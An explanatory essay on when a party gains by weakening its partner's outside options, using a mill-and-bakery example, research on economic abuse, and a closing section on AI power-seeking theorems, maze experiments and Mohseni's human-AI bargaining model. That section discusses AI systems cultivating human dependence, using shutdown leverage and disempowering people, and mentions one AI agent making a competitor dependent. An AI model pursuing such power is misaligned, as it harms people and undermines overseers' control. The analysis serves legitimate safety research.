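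The two routes may also differ in how likely bargaining is to fail. Better options for A shrink the surplus, which leaves less reason to agree. Muthoo notes that spouses who both try to improve their prospects outside the marriage may end up preferring divorce. In an experiment reported in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, pairs of subjects who had first done an easy task often failed to agree when the surplus was low, but every pair agreed when it was high. Weakening B enlarges the surplus, so on this evidence it should make agreement more likely.

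However, A may respond to B's weakness by asking for more. According to Powell's *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (1996), a weak party is more willing to concede but also faces larger demands, which it is more likely to refuse, so the net effect is unclear. In the model in Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each side chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk of breakdown. The mill therefore can't count on a q near zero if its weight of 0.8 comes from toughness, though this is less of a concern if the weight comes from patience.

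According to the formula, if agreement is otherwise certain, the mill stops gaining from a £10 rise in its own fallback once that rise makes the talks more than about 8 percent likely to fail. It still gains from cutting the bakery's fallback by £10 until the risk of failure reaches 20 percent.

These figures apply when fallbacks work as disagreement payoffs. If they are outside options, weakening the other side has a larger advantage over strengthening oneself, even with equal weights. Rosenkranz and Schmitz give an example with a total of 100, in which A's outside option is worth 10 and B's is worth 70, so A gets 30. Reducing B's option by 10 gains A the full 10, but adding 10 to A's own option gains A nothing, because 20 is still less than the 30 it already gets.

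### Costs to the partnership

Acquiring options costs something too. Muthoo mentions that Margaret Thatcher got Britain's Coal Board to build up a year's stock of coal before it faced the miners' union. The stock let the Board hold out through a strike, but a stock that large is expensive to build and store.

Effort spent on gaining bargaining power may also reduce what the two sides produce together. In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (2002), Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos model two sides that divide their resources between production and "guns", which could also stand for legal fees. Guns both improve a side's own prospects in a conflict and worsen the opponent's. When the sides split the surplus from avoiding conflict equally, the one that arms can claim more, while both bear the lost output. If the two sides are alike, both do better under a rule of division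 that gives less weight to what each could get by fighting, because each then spends less on guns.

Under the bargaining formula with p = 0.8, raising the mill's fallback by £10 gains the mill nothing if it also reduces the total value of cooperating by £2.50. Cutting the bakery's fallback by £10 benefits the mill as long as the total falls by less than £10. A strong agent can therefore profit from interference that considerably harms the partnership.

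*Estimating Intra-Household Bargaining Power When Outside Options Are Endogenous* (Chavas and Klein, 2020) discusses a study by Ramos of households in northern Ecuador. The study found that violence by husbands reduced what their wives could produce but increased the husbands' share of the household's resources enough to leave them better off. Chavas and Klein think the study may overstate that gain, because it assumed that wives could not respond, for instance by moving in with their parents or filing for divorce. In their own model, a spouse who can make a more damaging threat gets more control over household decisions even without carrying it out, and the household's total resources shrink only if the threat is carried out.

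### How far each route can go

The bakery's fallback can't fall much below zero, because its owner can always close the business. If p = 0.8 and agreement is certain, reducing that fallback from £40 to zero would raise the mill's payoff from £52 to £84, and the mill could gain little more this way. The mill's own fallback has no such limit. Each pound added to it is worth 20 pence to the mill until it reaches £60, when there is nothing left to gain from a deal. Above that, the mill does better alone and keeps every further pound. It would need a fallback of £84 to match what it could get by eliminating the bakery's, but it could keep gaining beyond that.

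The number of counterparts also matters. If the mill bargains separately with several bakeries, one new customer for its flour may improve its fallback in every negotiation. At p = 0.8, an option that improves the fallback by £10 is worth £2 per bakery, so with five bakeries it brings in £10, more than the £8 from weakening one of them. This works only if talks are unlikely to fail with several bakeries at once, because the new customer can buy only a limited amount of flour. But if all five bakeries buy from the same shops when they can't agree with the mill, closing off those shops weakens all five and brings in £40.

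Interference carries a risk of discovery that finding new customers usually doesn't. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each week that the bakery finds out and the mill loses £60 in fines or lost business. The expected loss of £6 reduces the £8 gain to £2, the same as the mill would gain by adding £10 to its own fallback.

The bakery may also find a new supplier. If that takes ten weeks, the mill will have gained £80 by then. Better customers would bring the mill £2 a week, so matching that gain would take forty weeks. A short planning horizon, in which only near consequences count towards the agent's objective, therefore favors weakening the counterpart. Weakening is also favored when the damage lasts, as when a rival mill closes and nobody reopens it, but the mill then can't undo a mistake.

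For changes small enough that a deal still makes sense, the comparison comes down to one inequality. Let an investment in A's own fallback add £1 in each of n negotiations, and let interference take £1 off the fallback in each of m. Weakening others is the better route when

m(1 − q)p − cost of interference > n[1 − (1 − q)p] − cost of own options

where the cost of interference includes the expected loss from discovery. Weakening others wins for a patient agent that almost always reaches agreement and whose counterparts rely on one alternative that is cheap to remove. Acquiring options wins when talks often fail, when A has little bargaining weight, or when one resource strengthens it against many parties whose alternatives it would have to remove one by one. Even where weakening beats acquiring options, A would do still better by improving its service if that adds as much to the total for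 less money.

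## When weakening a partner backfires

A bakery that has lost its alternatives may put less into the partnership if it expects to get less out. If it sees the loss coming, it may refuse to deal with the mill at all, or ask for money first. If it is already dependent, it can look for a way to end the dependence. Any of these reactions can cost the mill more than it gains from the bakery's weaker fallback, but none is certain.

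### Investment that never happens

Economists call it a hold-up problem when one party spends money that pays off only within a relationship, and the other then bargains for part of the return without having shared the cost. *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (Grout, 1984) analyzes a firm that invests and bargains over wages with a union. Without a binding contract, the union can claim a share of what the investment earns, so a machine effectively costs the shareholders more than its purchase price, and this effective cost rises with the union's power. Shareholders always lose from the lack of a contract. The union gains from it while its power is modest, but above a critical level of power it loses too, because the firm invests so little that there is little to share.

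Suppose the bakery can buy equipment that is useless without this mill's flour. The equipment raises their joint earnings by twenty times the square root of the amount spent, so spending £25 adds £100, £64 adds £160, and £100 adds £200. The bakery pays for the equipment and spends the amount that will leave it best off after the bargaining. With a binding contract, the two would choose to spend £100, which yields the largest gain after costs, and divide the remaining £100 according to their bargaining weights.

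| Mill's weight | Bakery invests | Extra joint earnings | Mill gets | Mill would get with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | £64 | £160 | £32 | £20 |
| 0.5 | £25 | £100 | £50 | £50 |
| 0.8 | £4 | £40 | £32 | £80 |

Without a contract, a mill with a weight of 0.8 earns no more than one with a weight of 0.2. The critical weight is one half in this example, but it depends on how earnings respond to investment.

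Interference discourages the bakery from investing when it makes the equipment less useful elsewhere. Under Nash's formula, taking a fixed £10 off the bakery's fallback costs the bakery the same amount whether it invests or not, so it has no reason to invest less. But suppose the bakery could earn three-eighths as much from the equipment with another mill's flour. Even against a mill with a weight of 0.8, it would keep half of what the equipment earns. It would invest £25, and the mill would get £50 instead of £32. A strong mill therefore gains by leaving the bakery's equipment some value elsewhere.

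Once the bakery has spent the £25, the mill could get £80 instead of £50 by making the equipment useless elsewhere. But if equipment lasts only one season, the bakery will invest just £4 the next time, and the mill will get £32 a season from then on. After two such seasons, the mill will have lost more than it gained. A mill that plans only one season ahead would interfere anyway.

Hold-up does not protect a customer who brings only money, because that customer has no investment to withhold. Even when a partner can invest, hold-up does not always reduce the investment. The parties can split a large investment into steps and settle up after each one, so that neither ever has much at stake. *Unobservable investment and the hold-up problem* describes a buyer who can invest, unseen by the seller, in making a good more valuable to himself. The seller makes all the offers and so has all the bargaining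 power. If the offers follow each other quickly enough, the buyer still invests the efficient amount, although the seller ends up with the entire surplus.

### Seeing the trap in advance

Some partnerships begin with one large outlay. Suppose the bakery needs a £60 oven before it can use the mill's new flour. Then the two can earn £100 together, which they split by Nash's rule with equal weights. If they fail to agree, the mill gets nothing, and the bakery gets d_B by baking with someone else's flour.

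By the time they bargain, the bakery has already spent the £60, so the cost of the oven doesn't affect the split. The bakery gets

d_B + (100 − d_B)/2 = 50 + d_B/2

The bakery's share covers the oven's £60 cost only if its fallback, d_B, is at least £20. At exactly £20, the bakery gets £60 and breaks even, and the mill gets £40. If the mill cuts the fallback to zero beforehand, the bakery can expect only £50, so it doesn't buy the oven and the mill gets nothing instead of £40.

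After the bakery has bought the oven, the same cut would gain the mill £10. A bakery that knows this won't buy the oven, even if its fallback is £20 today, unless something prevents the mill from cutting that fallback later. So merely being able to make the cut can cost the mill £40, and the mill would pay up to that much to give up the ability.

A higher bargaining weight makes the problem worse. If the mill's weight is p, the bakery gets 100(1 − p) + p d_B, and it buys the oven only if

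d_B ≥ [60 − 100(1 − p)]/p

At p = 0.8, the bakery needs a fallback of £50. A strong bargainer gains the most from weakening others, but a partner who looks ahead will want better protection against a strong bargainer than against a weak one.

The mill could instead pay for the damage in advance. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of markets in which customers find it costly to change suppliers, points out that it can be efficient to accept that hold-up will happen and compensate the victim up front. In the oven example, the mill could contribute £10 towards the oven and then cut the fallback to zero. It would get £50 from the bargaining, or £40 after the contribution, the same as if it had left the £20 fallback alone. If cutting the fallback costs anything, the mill ends up worse off. Against a bakery that looks ahead and breaks even, the mill can never earn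 more than the £40 that remains of the £100 after the cost of the oven.

### Giving the customer a way out

If the bakery has no fallback, the mill can gain by providing one. It could license another mill to make the new flour, so that the bakery could earn £20 without the first mill. The bakery would then buy the oven, and the first mill would get £40 instead of nothing.

*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) showed that a monopolist selling a new product may profit from inviting competitors into its market, a practice economists call second-sourcing. Customers who must pay a setup cost know that the monopolist can raise its price once they have paid. The monopolist can't credibly promise not to, but a competitor who arrives later can make high prices impossible.

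The gain depends on the setup cost. If the oven cost £50 or less, the bakery would buy it without a fallback, and every pound of fallback the mill provided would cost the mill 50 pence. Farrell and Gallini likewise found that when setup costs are small, the monopolist can typically earn as much without a commitment. Even with the £60 oven, the mill has no reason to raise the bakery's fallback above £20. A selfish seller will use second-sourcing to give customers only enough protection to get them to join.

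Sometimes a customer insists that its supplier license competitors. The economic consultancy Bates White describes how IBM, when it introduced its personal computer in 1981, required Intel to license AMD and others to make the processor so that IBM wouldn't depend on a single supplier. In 1986, when many computer makers had already built their products around Intel's design, Intel launched its new 386 processor as the sole supplier. The earlier licenses had helped get customers started, but they didn't oblige Intel to keep creating competitors for each new chip.

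### Customers who do not look ahead

This protection depends on foresight. Suppose the bakery sees that its fallback is £20 and buys the oven without asking whether that will last. The mill then cuts the fallback to zero and gets £50, which is £10 more than it would have got without interfering. The bakery also gets £50, but the oven cost it £60.

Competition can protect even a short-sighted customer, as Farrell and Klemperer show with a simple model. Suppose two mills can each supply the bakery for £50 a season, and changing mills would cost the bakery £10. In the second season, the bakery's current mill can charge almost £60, because buying from the other would cost at least £50 plus the £10 to change. Each mill knows that winning the bakery's business now will earn it an extra £10 later, so they undercut each other until the first season's price falls to £40. Over the two seasons the bakery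 pays £100, as it would if changing mills were free, and it only has to choose the cheapest option each season. If changing mills cost £20, the prices would be £30 and £70, and the total would still be £100.

In this model, locking customers in earns the mills nothing, because they have given the profit away in advance. Farrell and Klemperer doubt that real markets work so well. A very low first price attracts people who take the bargain and never come back. Sellers may also spend their expected profits on advertising instead of better deals. If one seller will have lower costs than the other next season, a customer who considers only today's price may choose the wrong seller. And a seller can exploit captive customers by letting quality slip, which is harder to prevent by contract than a price rise. On balance, Farrell and Klemperer expect switching costs to raise sellers' profits, although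 they knew of no convincing evidence from real markets and cited only a laboratory experiment in support.

They also describe a drawback of exploiting captive customers that doesn't depend on anyone's foresight. If a seller must charge old and new customers the same price, a high price drives the new ones to a competitor. The seller with the most captive customers gains the most from a high price, so it tends to lose ground to smaller rivals over time. Economies of scale can reverse this, because a large seller with much lower costs may still offer the lowest price.

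Foresight is also of limited use if customers can't tell which mill is interfering, because the threat of losing customers then doesn't restrain any particular mill. Suppose the bakery's fallback is £30, and it knows that some mills will secretly cut this to zero after it buys the oven, but not which ones. It gets £65 from an honest mill and £50 from a dishonest one. It will buy the oven as long as no more than one mill in three is dishonest, and in that case each dishonest mill gets £50 and each honest one gets £35. If more than a third are dishonest, the bakery stops buying from any of them, so honest mills lose its business too.

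When a supplier has many customers, they may even give up their alternatives for nothing. Farrell and Klemperer cite models of exclusive contracts in which a new competitor needs several customers to survive. Suppose a second mill would open only if at least three of the five bakeries in town were free to buy from it. Once three have signed exclusive contracts with the first mill, the other two lose nothing by signing, since the second mill won't open. If every bakery expects the others to sign, none can hold out for compensation, because refusing alone wouldn't bring in the second mill. All five end up dependent on the first mill, although they would have been better off if they had all refused.

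### How the weaker side restores the balance

A party that is already dependent can still try to reduce its dependence. Emerson believed that unbalanced relationships tend to change, and he called the four ways of evening them out "balancing operations". The weaker party can find other sources, form a coalition, lose interest in what the stronger party provides (which he called withdrawal), or make itself more valued, for example by giving the stronger party recognition and status.

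Suppose the mill's bargaining weight is 0.8 and it has taken £10 off the bakery's fallback, which moves £8 a week from the bakery to the mill. The bakery would pay up to £8 a week to restore its fallback. A higher weight for the mill increases both its gain from interfering and the bakery's gain from undoing the interference, and whatever either of them spends on this contest is lost to both. The bakery may also respond by turning to products that need less flour. If that reduces the total value of cooperating by £15, the mill loses £12, more than the £8 it gained by interfering.

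A coalition can pay for a remedy that none of its members would pay for alone. If the mill closes off shops that five bakeries rely on, it gains £40 a week, £8 from each of them. Keeping a second mill in business might cost £30 a week. No single bakery would pay that to recover £8, but the five together would come out £10 ahead. An agent that weakens many counterparts at once gives them all the same reason to organize. They still have to agree on who pays, and each would prefer that the others did. It also helps the mill if the bakeries don't know each other.

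The students in Bacharach and Lawler's experiment expected bargainers to think mostly about their own alternatives. If bargainers do, the party that has lost some of its alternatives may be more alert than the party that could gain from taking them away.

A partner that doesn't notice it is becoming dependent has no reason to resist. A gradual loss is easier to miss than a sudden one, and by the time the partner notices, it may no longer have the money or contacts to replace what it has lost.

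### Husbands who sabotage their wives' work

Some of the best human evidence on weakening a partner comes from research on couples. Some abusive men keep their partners awake before a job interview, turn off alarm clocks, or fail to show up for promised child care. Anderberg and Rainer's *Economic Abuse* (2013) cites a study of 753 women on welfare in Michigan, in which 48 percent of those who had suffered severe violence in the previous year also reported direct interference with their work.

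Anderberg and Rainer ask when a husband would gain from such sabotage even if he took no pleasure in it. In their model, each spouse divides time between paid work and work at home. Both benefit from what either does at home, so each wants the other to do less paid work and more at home. The husband can give his wife money, partly for her benefit and partly so that she does less paid work. He can also reduce the wage she could earn, for example by being rude to her employer. The model assumes sabotage has no other direct effect.

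In the model, the husband first decides whether to sabotage, then each spouse decides how much money to give the other, and finally each decides how to spend their time. The spouses don't bargain over a surplus, and the wife can't leave.

What the husband gains from sabotage depends on how his wife's wage compares with his own:

- If her wage is very low, the money he would give her anyway is enough for her to choose to stay at home. A still lower wage would change nothing.
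- If her wage is somewhat higher, she would take a job unless he gave her more than he would like to. Lowering her wage lets him keep her at home for less money, or gets her to work fewer hours if she has already taken a job.
- If her wage is high, her earnings matter too much to him, and a small cut in her wage would do little to reduce her hours.

In the model, the husband's decisions give a weight of μ to his wife's well-being and 1 − μ to his own, where μ lies between 0 and one half. In one worked example, he gains from sabotage if her wage, as a fraction of his, lies between μ/[2(1 − μ)] and one half. That range is about 6 to 50 percent when μ = 0.1, 17 to 50 percent when μ = 0.25, and 33 to 50 percent when μ = 0.4. It disappears at μ = 0.5, when he cares as much about her as about himself. The two then want the same division of time, so damaging her earnings would only make the household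 poorer. Any agent, human or AI, that gave its counterpart's welfare as much weight as its own would have little to gain from making the counterpart poorer.

Under Nash's formula, the mill gains a share of every pound it takes off the bakery's fallback, whether that fallback is large or small. The husband in this model gains from sabotage only when his wife's wage is in a middle range, because he wants her time but also benefits from her income. He has no motive for sabotage if the couple can buy household services and her wage is high enough to make that worthwhile.

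The model also shows that helping the weaker party can shift the danger to other women. A wage subsidy for women may lift some out of the dangerous range, but it brings others into it, because women who would have stayed at home now consider taking a job. Anderberg and Rainer stress that their analysis is purely theoretical and that little was known about how much these incentives matter in practice.

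### What happened to women in Finland

*The Dynamics of Abusive Relationships* (Adams-Prassl, Huttunen and colleagues, 2023) measures what happens to women's work when they move in with an abusive man. The researchers linked Finnish police reports from 2006 to 2019 with tax records and population records that show who lives with whom. They identified couples in which the police at some point received a report of the man's violence against the woman, and followed the women's jobs and earnings from five years before the couple moved in together to five years after.

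They compared each of these women with five others who had moved in with a partner at the same time, with no later report of violence. Before the move, the women in both groups were similar in age, education, employment and earnings, and their partners were similar too. The two groups' employment and earnings followed the same path until the women moved in, then immediately diverged. Over the next five years, the employment rate of women with abusive partners was 6.4 percentage points lower than the comparison group's. They also earned €1,750 a year less, a difference equal to 26 percent of their earnings before the move.

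About half of the victims also had relationships without a reported assault, so the researchers compared the same women across relationships to test whether they would have lost earnings with any partner. In the two years after moving in, a victim earned 20.2 percent less in the abusive relationship than in the others, after adjusting for her earlier earnings and for what happened to comparable women. The abusive men's other partners also lost work, including women who never reported violence. This suggests a pattern in the men's behavior rather than one bad match.

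The researchers found little support for other explanations. The losses were almost as large among women who had no additional children in the first years, and there was no sign that the women's employers or local job markets had been doing worse. Employment barely fell among the partners of men whom the police had recorded as violent only against people other than their partners. *The Dynamics of Abusive Relationships* (Adams, Huttunen and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, groups the men somewhat differently and finds that those who were violent against women in any capacity imposed economic costs on all their female partners.

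The abusive men did not earn more to make up for what their partners lost, so the households became poorer. If the men were deliberately making their partners dependent, they gave up some of their household's income to do it.

### Why the losses peak in the middle

Women with middling prospects had the largest losses. Those who had finished high school but not college lost more employment than either dropouts or college graduates. When the women were grouped by earlier earnings, the middle third lost the most. Their losses were clearly larger than the top third's, but the difference from the bottom third was less statistically certain. The same pattern appeared among the men's partners who had not reported violence, so differences in who goes to the police probably don't explain it.

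To explain the peak, Adams-Prassl and colleagues developed a two-period model in which a woman doesn't know at first whether her partner is abusive. An abusive man can be violent, which reveals that he is abusive, or he can control her in ways that are harder to recognize. Either tactic makes it harder for her to work. If she stops working in the first period, she can't earn anything in the second, so she gains less by leaving.

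A woman with very poor prospects is unlikely to leave even when she knows her partner is abusive, so he doesn't need to damage her prospects to keep her. A woman with excellent prospects would stay only if he damaged them severely, which would cost the household a large income and make her more likely to recognize the abuse and leave. When a woman's prospects fall between these extremes, a moderate amount of control can be enough to keep her from leaving.

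The mill faces a similar calculation if it plans to raise its price so far that staying will be worth only £50 to a bakery. Suppose each bakery that stays will then bring the mill £30, and the mill must spend £10 to reduce a bakery's outside option by £10. A bakery that could get £40 elsewhere will stay anyway. One that could get £60 will stay if the mill spends £10, which leaves the mill £20. One that could get £90 would cost £40 to keep, more than it would bring in. An agent that weakens others to keep them would therefore concentrate on those who would gain only a little by leaving.

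The study supports this account but does not prove it. The records show lost jobs and earnings, but not what the men did or why. Violence can make it hard for a woman to work even if her partner is not trying to keep her dependent, and the model also allows for men who enjoy control for its own sake. The timing suggests that something besides the violence in the police reports was involved, because employment fell as soon as couples moved in together, while about half of them had their first report two years or more later. But surveys suggest that only about a tenth of physical assaults in Finland are reported to the police, so violence may have begun long before the first report.

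Better evidence that outside options matter comes from changes in the demand for women's work, which the researchers tracked across Finnish regions and levels of education, based on which industries each group worked in. When women's job prospects improved, abusive couples became 5 percentage points more likely to break up in a given period, while similar couples without reported violence became less likely to. Earlier research had found less domestic violence where women could earn more, and many economists took this to mean that women had gained bargaining power within their relationships. Adams-Prassl and colleagues show that part of the decline may come from women leaving. A man who wants to keep his partner therefore has reason to fear her having a good job, whatever its effect on bargaining at home.

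Someone with good economic prospects can still be dependent in other ways. *Study shows how domestic abusers build 'trauma bonds' with victims*, from the University of Cambridge, describes interviews by the researcher Mags Lesiak with eighteen women who had suffered repeated violence. Lesiak chose women who were economically independent, and many had lived apart from the abuser during the relationship. She argues that the men had intentionally built a strong attachment long before they left visible marks. The women could afford to leave and still found it hard, so a measure of dependence based on earnings would miss cases like theirs. Eighteen interviews can't show how common such cases are.

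## Whether AI systems with many different goals would want others to depend on them

The mill is run to make money, and the husband in Anderberg and Rainer's model wants his wife's time, so we can work out what each would gain from the other side's weakness. Nobody knows what goals future AI systems will have. Researchers have therefore looked for things that would help an agent whatever its goal, such as staying in operation, having money or being well informed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2012 that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such things. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that many if not all of these things are forms of power.

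If power helps with most goals, and other people's dependence is a kind of power, AI systems with very different goals might all have a reason to make others depend on them. Some mathematical results support the idea that power helps with most goals. It is much less clear that these systems would seek power through dependence, because an agent can also become powerful by needing nobody.

### Counting the goals an agent could reach

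The best-known theorems on this subject come from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). Thorstad describes their model in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), then criticizes the conclusions people draw from it. In the model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ below 1.

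The power of a state s is how well an agent could do from there onwards, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total discounted reward an agent gets by starting at s and acting as well as possible. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being at s now, because power concerns the future. The fraction in front converts what remains into an amount per step.

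Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room that leads to three places where it could stay forever. Each of the four endings has a random reward between 0 and 1. The power of the shutdown state is the average of one reward, 0.5, and the power of the room is the average of the highest of three rewards, 0.75. The room leads to the best of the four endings three times out of four, so about three-quarters of patient agents with random goals would rather enter it than shut down.

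Turner and colleagues proved that if the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power for most goals. "Most" here means that at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards favor the first state as favor the second. They also proved that, under certain conditions, moving towards more options tends to be the best choice.

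The model contains only one agent. Other people are part of its environment and respond to its actions according to fixed rules. They have no goals or alternatives of their own, so the model can't represent the agent weakening another party. A dependent customer agrees to more, which might open up more futures for the agent. But better service might open up the same futures, and the definition would assign the agent the same power in either case. Turner and colleagues conjectured from their results that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they did not prove it.

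### Two agents in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, added a second agent, so that one agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI. Both move around a simulated maze of 31 cells. The human first learns, alone, how best to pursue each of many random goals. The AI then learns to pursue its own random goals, which are unrelated to the human's. The human's behavior stays fixed during this stage because Harris and Suo assume that a powerful AI would learn much faster than people do. For every pair of positions, they calculated each agent's power, averaged over both agents' possible goals.

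In the first version, the agents could pass through each other, and a discount factor of 0.1 meant that they cared about little beyond the next step. The human had more power when the AI had fewer options. From the same cell, the human's power was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction, where it could move in more directions. The AI's power hardly depended on where the human was.

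Harris and Suo then barred the agents from occupying the same cell, so that each could block the other, and also tried a discount factor of 0.99. The table gives the correlation between the two agents' power across all positions. A negative number means positions that gave one agent more power tended to give the other less.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
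| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lost power by standing next to each other. It increased the conflict between far-sighted agents. The AI's power was now highest when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to block the way out. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

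The AI, however, has excluded the trapped human without making the human dependent on it. It supplies nothing the human needs and offers no agreement the human could refuse. The human would be better off if the AI vanished, because the corridor would be open again. The AI gains by controlling where the human can be because rewards in the maze depend on both agents' positions. Exclusion becomes dependence only when the excluder also supplies what the excluded party now lacks. A mill that closes off the shops makes the bakery dependent because the mill itself sells flour.

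The experiments show that agents with unrelated goals can gain from limiting each other's options, at least in one small maze with a human who can't adapt to the AI's arrival, but they don't show that an AI would want others to depend on it.

### What the theorems leave open

Tarsney asks what we can predict about a rational agent if we know nothing about its goals except that it has some. In this account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one option lets an agent do everything another option allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

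Which of two options gives an agent more useful power depends on its goal, as a version of the proof with four possible outcomes shows. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a one-in-three chance of each of the others. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to one-half, leaving one-sixth for each of the rest. An agent that finds only one outcome bad should take the first option, because it avoids that outcome for certain. An agent that finds only one outcome good should take the second, because it gets that outcome with probability one-half instead of one-third.

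An agent choosing between acquiring options and making others dependent on it is in a similar position. Better household customers let the mill do more if the bakery leaves, while making the bakery dependent lets the mill get more if the bakery stays. Neither choice gives the mill every possibility the other does. So even if nearly all agents want power, they wouldn't necessarily seek it by making people depend on them.

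Tarsney also leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. When people want different things and won't defer to each other, one person's gain in power comes at least partly at the others' expense.

According to Tarsney, predictions based on instrumental convergence are more reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. But an agent that could bring about whatever it wanted would have no use for others' dependence on it. Dependence is most useful among many agents who need one another, and Tarsney thinks convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what an agent will do in that situation.

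Thorstad objects to inferring what agents will pursue from what would help them. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but we shouldn't expect Thorstad to rob a bank, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To establish a risk of catastrophe, one would have to show that AI systems would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. It would take much less to show that they would make others depend on them, since many people who would never rob a bank have made themselves hard to replace at work.

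Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by counting possible goals. We could replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had 97 states and the room still led to three places, the best ending would be in Dreamland for 97 out of 100 possible goals. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there and stay. Either this is a very easy way to make AI safe, or a sophisticated agent would regard all those states as much the same. If it would, the number of states beyond the room is also a poor reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

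Training shapes an AI system's goals, so they are not random. Thorstad points out that someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her is not merely lucky to have that preference instead of the reverse. Tarsney doesn't claim that actual systems will have random goals, but replies that the probability of power-seeking needn't be high to matter, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

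A more useful reply is to ask what a particular system would gain overall. Carlsmith does this in the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, after conceding that some earlier work left the idea of convergence too vague. Whether an AI has reason to seek power against people's wishes depends on how good its alternative is, how much it wants the power, what it would have to do to get it, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

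Carlsmith describes an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking the company's payment system. She has an even chance of success, would have to lie, and would then spend her life on the run. An employee who never writes down how the payment system works stands to gain much less, but he breaks no law, runs little risk of punishment, and can describe everything he does as part of his job. Many considerations that would deter an AI from trying to take over would not deter it from becoming hard to replace. At least one AI agent has already made a competitor dependent on it while trading, though one case is little evidence of how common this is.

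### A bargain between people and AI

Unlike the trapped human in the maze, people today supply AI systems with labor, chips and electricity. Some economists hope this dependence will continue to protect people. Erik Brynjolfsson, for example, has written that people keep their bargaining power as long as they remain indispensable. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines this hope with a bargaining model.

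People and an AI divide one unit of resources, and the AI uses its share to pursue a goal. The AI is fully productive only if people get enough to sustain their labor, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise its productivity drops to a fraction θ, which measures its independence from people. Without people, an AI with θ = 0.7 could produce 70 percent as much from the same resources.

If people and AI fail to agree, people lose a fraction δ of the well-being they had before AI existed. Mohseni calls this loss the cost of conflict, though it could come from AI outbidding people for land, energy and materials as well as from war. The two sides settle by Nash's bargaining rule, where p is the AI's bargaining weight.

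Mohseni proves that whenever the two sides agree, the human share never rises as θ, δ or p grows. Raising θ corresponds to acquiring options, because a more independent AI loses less by giving people a smaller share. Raising δ makes the human fallback worse. Making people dependent on AI would also do this, because people who had forgotten how to run a power grid without it would lose more if cooperation stopped.

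Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands. Under Mohseni's formula for human well-being, people then need 20 percent of all resources to be as well off as before AI. Suppose also that they need 10 percent to keep working. An AI that cares nothing for them will give up at most the fraction of its output that depends on their cooperation, 1 − θ. An agreement can therefore leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if θ is below 0.8.

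Even then, people may not get their 20 percent. If the AI has almost all the bargaining weight, it pays only what they will accept or what keeps them working, whichever is more:

| Former well-being people would lose without a deal (δ) | Resources people get |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 38% or more | 10% |

Once people would lose about 38 percent by turning to their fallback, the AI gains nothing by making that fallback worse, because it still needs them to work.

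The theorem describes how the terms change with the conditions. It does not show that an AI would choose to change the conditions, because the model assumes that becoming independent and damaging the human fallback both take no resources. An actual AI would have to compare the resources each requires, as in the mill's case.

### When the AI no longer needs anyone

People's dependence stops being valuable to an AI at θ = 1. An AI that produces just as much without people, doesn't care about them and has nothing to fear from them would keep everything, however strong or weak their fallback was. It would have no reason to make a deal with them, so it would gain nothing from weakening their fallback. Mohseni does not discuss whether an AI would cultivate dependence, but the model implies that doing so serves an AI only while people still supply something it needs.

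An AI that could do all its own work might still depend on people for permission to keep running, if its operators could switch it off. Mohseni treats this as leverage that comes from the damage people can do. If people could destroy a quarter of what a fully independent AI would produce, it would be willing to leave them up to a quarter of the resources to prevent that. A worse human fallback would again help the AI, because people with more to lose would settle for less. Mohseni expects this leverage to fade too, unless the damage people can do grows as fast as the AI's output.

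An AI that needs nobody may still harm people by taking their resources, but then it has no interest in whether they depend on it. Mohseni gives the example of horses and mules in the United States. Their numbers fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, though they depended on their owners as much as before.

The prediction that people will lose their leverage assumes that, as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent, gains bargaining weight, and can better withstand anything people do, while conflict becomes more harmful to people. Mohseni states these assumptions but does not prove them. For example, new kinds of work for people could keep appearing, in which case AI might continue to depend on people.

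Mohseni answers several objections:

- People may keep well-paid work even if AI is better at everything, because AI's time is limited. Mohseni replies that this only shows people would add something. To stay as well off as before, they must add more than the share of resources they need.
- Competing AI systems might bid up the price of human cooperation. They would, but never above what that cooperation is worth to them, which falls to nothing as they become independent.
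- Growth might make people very cheap to support. Mohseni agrees, but an AI that gains nothing from people and doesn't care about them has no reason to pay even a small cost.
- An independent AI might simply leave people alone. Mohseni accepts that people would then lose nothing, but doubts that an AI whose goals could always use more resources would leave theirs untouched.
- Laws might protect people. Mohseni replies that this moves the question to whoever enforces the laws, and whether they care about people.

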